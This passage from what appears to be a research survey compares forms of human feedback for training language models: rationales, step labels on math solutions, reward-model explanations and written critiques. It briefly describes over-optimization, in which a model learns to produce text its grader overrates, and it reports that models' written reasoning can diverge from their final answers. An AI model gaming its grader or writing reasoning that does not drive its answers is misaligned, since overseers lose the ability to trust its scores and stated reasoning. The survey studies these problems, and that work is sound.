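CH-Wang and colleagues timed their full protocol at 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for only choosing the better one. An average pair received about ten highlights and 40 ticked boxes, which nobody could add in the extra 36 seconds. Either highlighting replaced some of the work of comparing the answers, or the two times came from people or items that weren't comparable. The baseline is also slow, at seven minutes per choice, because annotators had to read a source document and two long answers.

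Giving reasons took far longer in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), in which 21 people each judged 100 items for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness. A verdict took 56 to 57 seconds, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes on average, so a verdict with reasons took about six times as long as a verdict alone. Talking through a whole judgement is more thorough than ticking boxes, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A team should therefore time its own form of feedback before relying on the 9% figure.

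### Which explanations people can repair

A person can correct the explanation that leads to an answer instead of marking the answer itself. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, tested this on a two-step system. The first step writes an explanation from a passage and a question, and the second answers the question from the explanation alone, so the explanation determines the answer. The system resembles an extract-then-classify model, but with written text in place of highlights.

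They tested five explanation formats on general and medical questions, using only questions where all five had led to a wrong answer. Annotators located the error, described it and suggested a fix without revealing the correct answer. GPT-3.5 then revised the explanation and answered again.

| Format of the explanation | General: fix carried out | General: answer now right | Medical: fix carried out | Medical: answer now right |
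|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences from the passage | 50% | 30% | 71% | 15% |
| Quotations with a comment on each | 52% | 38% | 63% | 20% |
| Plan built from fixed operations | 58% | 39% | 56% | 9% |
| List of subquestions | 49% | 37% | 59% | 14% |
| Decision tree | 56% | 38% | 70% | 17% |

Annotators found the format with only relevant sentences easiest to comment on, but it led to the fewest correct answers on general questions. Quotations with comments did well on both sets. On a question about whether vitamin D deficiency is related to a joint condition, annotators objected that the research had no control group, which is easy to say in a comment but hard to express in a plan that allows only a few operations.

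The medical results are poor. GPT-3.5 applied most of the corrections, but at most a fifth of the answers became right. The possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would get a third right on average, though these were cases the system had already failed. A current model would probably make better use of the corrections.

Time is the bigger obstacle. Correcting a medical explanation took 379 to 494 seconds on average, depending on the format. The annotators knew the right answer and could have entered it in a few seconds. Correcting the explanation is worthwhile only if it also helps with other questions, and this experiment measured only whether it fixed the answer to the same question.

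### Adding reasons to preference pairs

A reason can also accompany a verdict during training. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, the first version of the paper whose theoretical bound on preference pairs came up earlier, add it as a second task. Ordinary preference training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Their version also trains the model to explain the choice:

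total loss = preference loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, answers, which is better)

P is the probability the model assigns to the written reason, and γ sets how much the reason counts. When γ is zero, this is ordinary preference training.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts alone needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons against its starting version, as judged by GPT-4o. When reasons were added to the verdicts, it needed 3,000 pairs, and with more data it won over 66%. On one dataset, the average length of its answers also fell from 2,021 to 364. Many of the reasons were that an answer was concise, so writing shorter answers may be a large part of what the model learned from them.

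The model being trained generated these reasons itself by explaining verdicts it had been given. The threefold saving is therefore in the number of verdicts needed, and the reasons required no extra human work. Model-generated reasons are a strong baseline, so a team that pays people to explain their preferences should check that the human explanations do better.

Just and colleagues also trained models on altered reasons. Against a model trained on the original reasons, a model trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons, and one trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. The content of the reasons clearly matters, but shuffling isn't a neutral control. Models trained without reasons won up to about 40% of comparisons against models trained with them, so training on shuffled reasons was worse than training on none. Comparing the original reasons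 with no reasons is a better way to measure how much they contributed.

Reward models can learn from human reasons as well. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward model lists its reasons and then says which of two answers is better. Training uses the product of two scores:

reward = match with human reasons × correct verdict (1 or 0)

The match score is higher when the model lists the human reasons near the top. Suppose a person gave three reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Each match is scored by the fraction of reasons up to that point that match, so the first scores 1/1 and the second scores 2/3. Dividing their sum by the three human reasons gives 0.56. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. Explanation regularization usually adds its two losses, so a model can offset a higher loss on one with a lower loss on the other. Multiplying the scores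 mostly prevents this, because a correct verdict with no matching reasons also earns nothing.

A reward model's reasons seem to be informative even when its verdicts are right. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match a reference judgement. They report that the consistency of a reward model's reasons predicted how well language models trained with it performed, beyond what its verdict accuracy predicted.

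### Finding out what a reward model rewards

A reward model can have a fault like the classifier's reliance on "Spielberg". For example, it might give a higher score to any answer that sounds formal. Most reward models output only a number, so someone has to find the fault before correcting it.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to propose such explanations and tested each one by editing the answers. Given two answers with different scores, the explainer names a behavior that may account for the gap, such as breaking a solution into steps. Another model adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation passes. The explainer then trains on preference pairs that rank passing explanations above failing ones.

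For one reward model, this training raised the explainer's pass rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About half of the trained explainer's explanations were therefore still wrong, or at least unconfirmed. Anyone who used untested explanations to correct a reward model would often be trying to fix faults it didn't have.

From the explanations that passed, He and colleagues listed six suspicious preferences in the reward model. One is for polished wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" over "You can expect around 70% accuracy." To correct these preferences, they added the favored features to the worse answer in existing preference pairs and retrained the model to still prefer the better answer. For comparison, they also retrained it on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on a test of resistance to such features.

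| Reward model | Before | More ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Targeted pairs did best each time, but ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On a test of general judgement, the targeted models' scores changed by −1.3 to +1.7 points.

Language models were used for every step here, including judging which of the reward model's habits were superficial. That judgement would be a good use of a person's time, because reading a list of six habits takes a few minutes and each rejection would apply to every answer the reward model scores, much as the biologist's judgement about agar applied to every leaf. A mistaken rejection would also affect every answer. For example, one of the six habits is a preference for answers that mention related uses,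 which some users would want.

### Checking the answer or marking the steps

When a language model writes out a solution to a math problem, a person can judge the final answer or mark the step where the solution first goes wrong. Xu and colleagues use growth rates to show that, in theory, marking the first mistake makes learning far easier, but its advantage was less clear in the early experiments.

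In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models to solve grade-school math problems. Some models learned only from whether final answers were right, and others learned from full solutions written by people. The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among 96 attempts at each problem, one using final answers and the other using human labels on steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Steps before it counted as right and the rest as wrong, so marking 1,560 solutions produced 9,856 step labels.

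| The model learned from | Chooses among attempts by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

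Final answers were nearly as good as full solutions for training models to answer correctly, and they required much less labeling. A final answer is one to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while a written solution is hundreds of tokens long. The written solutions mattered more for the quality of the reasoning.

The human step labels, by contrast, added little. In the last two rows, they reduced wrong steps from 4.4% to 3.5%, but the raters disagreed so much that the figures could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 8%. The labels probably added little because the reward model trained on final answers learned to check steps without them. Uesato and colleagues found that this model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, apparently because checking the steps was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn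 that this may be specific to math, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) got a clearer result with harder problems and far more feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems. On 234 questions from newer science and math exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

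The step-trained model needed hundreds of thousands of human labels, while the answer-trained model needed none, because a computer can check the final answers to these problems. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two kinds of label would take similar effort in fields where nobody can check the answer automatically, because a person has to look for a mistake before calling a solution correct and can stop at the first one. For that reason, they collected most of their labels only up to the first wrong step. The argument is sound for solutions that people have to read line by line, but they didn't measure labelling time.

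They also compared the two kinds of feedback on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labelers. Step feedback gave better results at every training set size. The gap was smallest for small sets, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little benefit.

When choosing solutions to label, Lightman and colleagues favored convincing wrong ones, which reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current reward model. Each was certain to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. In the simulated comparison, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

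### Can people find the wrong step?

Step feedback relies on annotators agreeing about where a solution fails. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured this agreement on 237 written solutions, most of them annotated by physicists. In one round, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on the exact first wrong step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the first wrong step to 64%.

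Steps are still worth checking, because in the same data 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct answer contained a reasoning error that checking only the answers would have missed. The study recorded the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the final answer. A model trained on these marks may therefore learn to avoid a harmless early slip while the step that made the answer wrong goes unmarked.

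Many researchers now try to avoid human step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that marks each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the answer. The model receives a reward only when the verdict is right. If careful marking leads to better verdicts, training improves the marking too. The method deliberately uses this effect, which Uesato and colleagues had found by accident. A 4-billion-parameter model became good at finding mistakes after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong.

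The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still lag behind labels from people or from language models acting as judges. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer a question. The research team agreed with it on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 runs. When a stronger model checked the labels, its agreement with them (kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Whether a reasoning step adds "new useful information" seems to be a subjective judgment for models as well as people.

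People still mark model output where no simple check exists. CH-Wang and colleagues doubted that their highlights would suit code, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar scheme for coding agents. People rate each step of an agent's behavior as positive, neutral or negative, and training makes the positive steps more probable and the negative steps less probable.

### Written feedback while the model trains

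A short story or a research plan has no answer to check and often no single wrong step, but a person can still write a critique of it. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained a model to write answers that fit a given piece of feedback, so that users could later ask for the kind that gets praise. On summarization, the model matched a standard reinforcement learning method using 20% as many samples.

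In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write stories of about 1,000 words and another to plan AI safety experiments. A second copy of each model graded the output so that an expert didn't have to read everything. Training against such a grader can lead to *over-optimization*, in which the model learns to produce text that the grader overrates, so its scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of its work falls. Ye and Benton therefore periodically asked the expert to critique the latest work during training, and retrained the grader on those critiques.

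They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 samples. For stories, critiques matched that improvement with a third of the samples and reached about 80% of it with a twentieth. For research plans, critiques matched it with a tenth of the samples.

Critiques were much more useful than scores. A grader trained only on the expert's scores went wrong within 200 training steps after every update, despite having as many samples as the most successful version. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. However, the grader trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, which alone could have made it more reliable.

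The "expert" was a stronger language model, so the savings are in samples, not human time. If a judgement with reasons takes a person six times as long as a bare score, a rough estimate based on the timings from *PERSONAJUDGE*, the total time would double with a third as many samples, fall by 40% with a tenth, and fall by 70% with a twentieth. Even the smallest of these story runs started with 3,000 critiques, which would take one person 250 hours at five minutes each.

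Ye and Benton tried asking for critiques of samples on which the grader was inconsistent, or of samples on which it disagreed with the expert. Neither method worked better than choosing samples at random, though they ran each method only once or twice. The graders received the critiques as part of their instructions and could use only five to ten at a time, which may be why the result differs from the one for math solutions.

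### Whether the reasoning changes or only its description

A model that learns to write better reasoning steps from human corrections may still produce its answers by the same internal process. Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps a model writes needn't represent its internal reasoning. One of their models had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". It then correctly multiplied 6 by 2, so correcting those sentences would make the solution readable but wouldn't improve the arithmetic.

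The best-known evidence for step feedback doesn't address this problem. Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train a reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions, which they had only fine-tuned to write one step per line. The reward model improved accuracy by selecting better solutions from a fixed set.

Training can also improve a model's answers without clearly improving its reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues further trained a model on final answers after it had learned from written solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. Among the right answers, the share with wrong steps went from 11.4% to 12.1%. That increase was too small to be significant, but there was no sign that the reasoning had improved.

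Written reasoning is more closely tied to the answer than a highlight added afterwards, because the model produces the steps first and can use them when it writes the answer. But it doesn't have to use them. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read models' reasoning and tried to predict whether the final response would be safe. Several reported that reasoning that looked safe, or that recognized a request as harmful, could still be followed by a response that contradicted it. They also found the work slow and tiring.

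The system that Malaviya and colleagues tested guarantees a closer connection, because the step that answers the question receives only the explanation. The passage can then affect the answer only through the corrected explanation, although the model can still draw on what it learned in training. With this restriction, the system got between 54% and 69% of answers to general questions exactly right, depending on the format, compared with 70% when the model answered directly from the passage.

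The edits used in *RewardExplainer* could also test whether other models use their written reasoning. After training a model on corrected steps, researchers can change a number in its reasoning, let it continue from there, and see whether the answer changes to match. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using that step, unless the continuation points out or corrects the altered number. Someone therefore has to read the continuations as well as count the answers.
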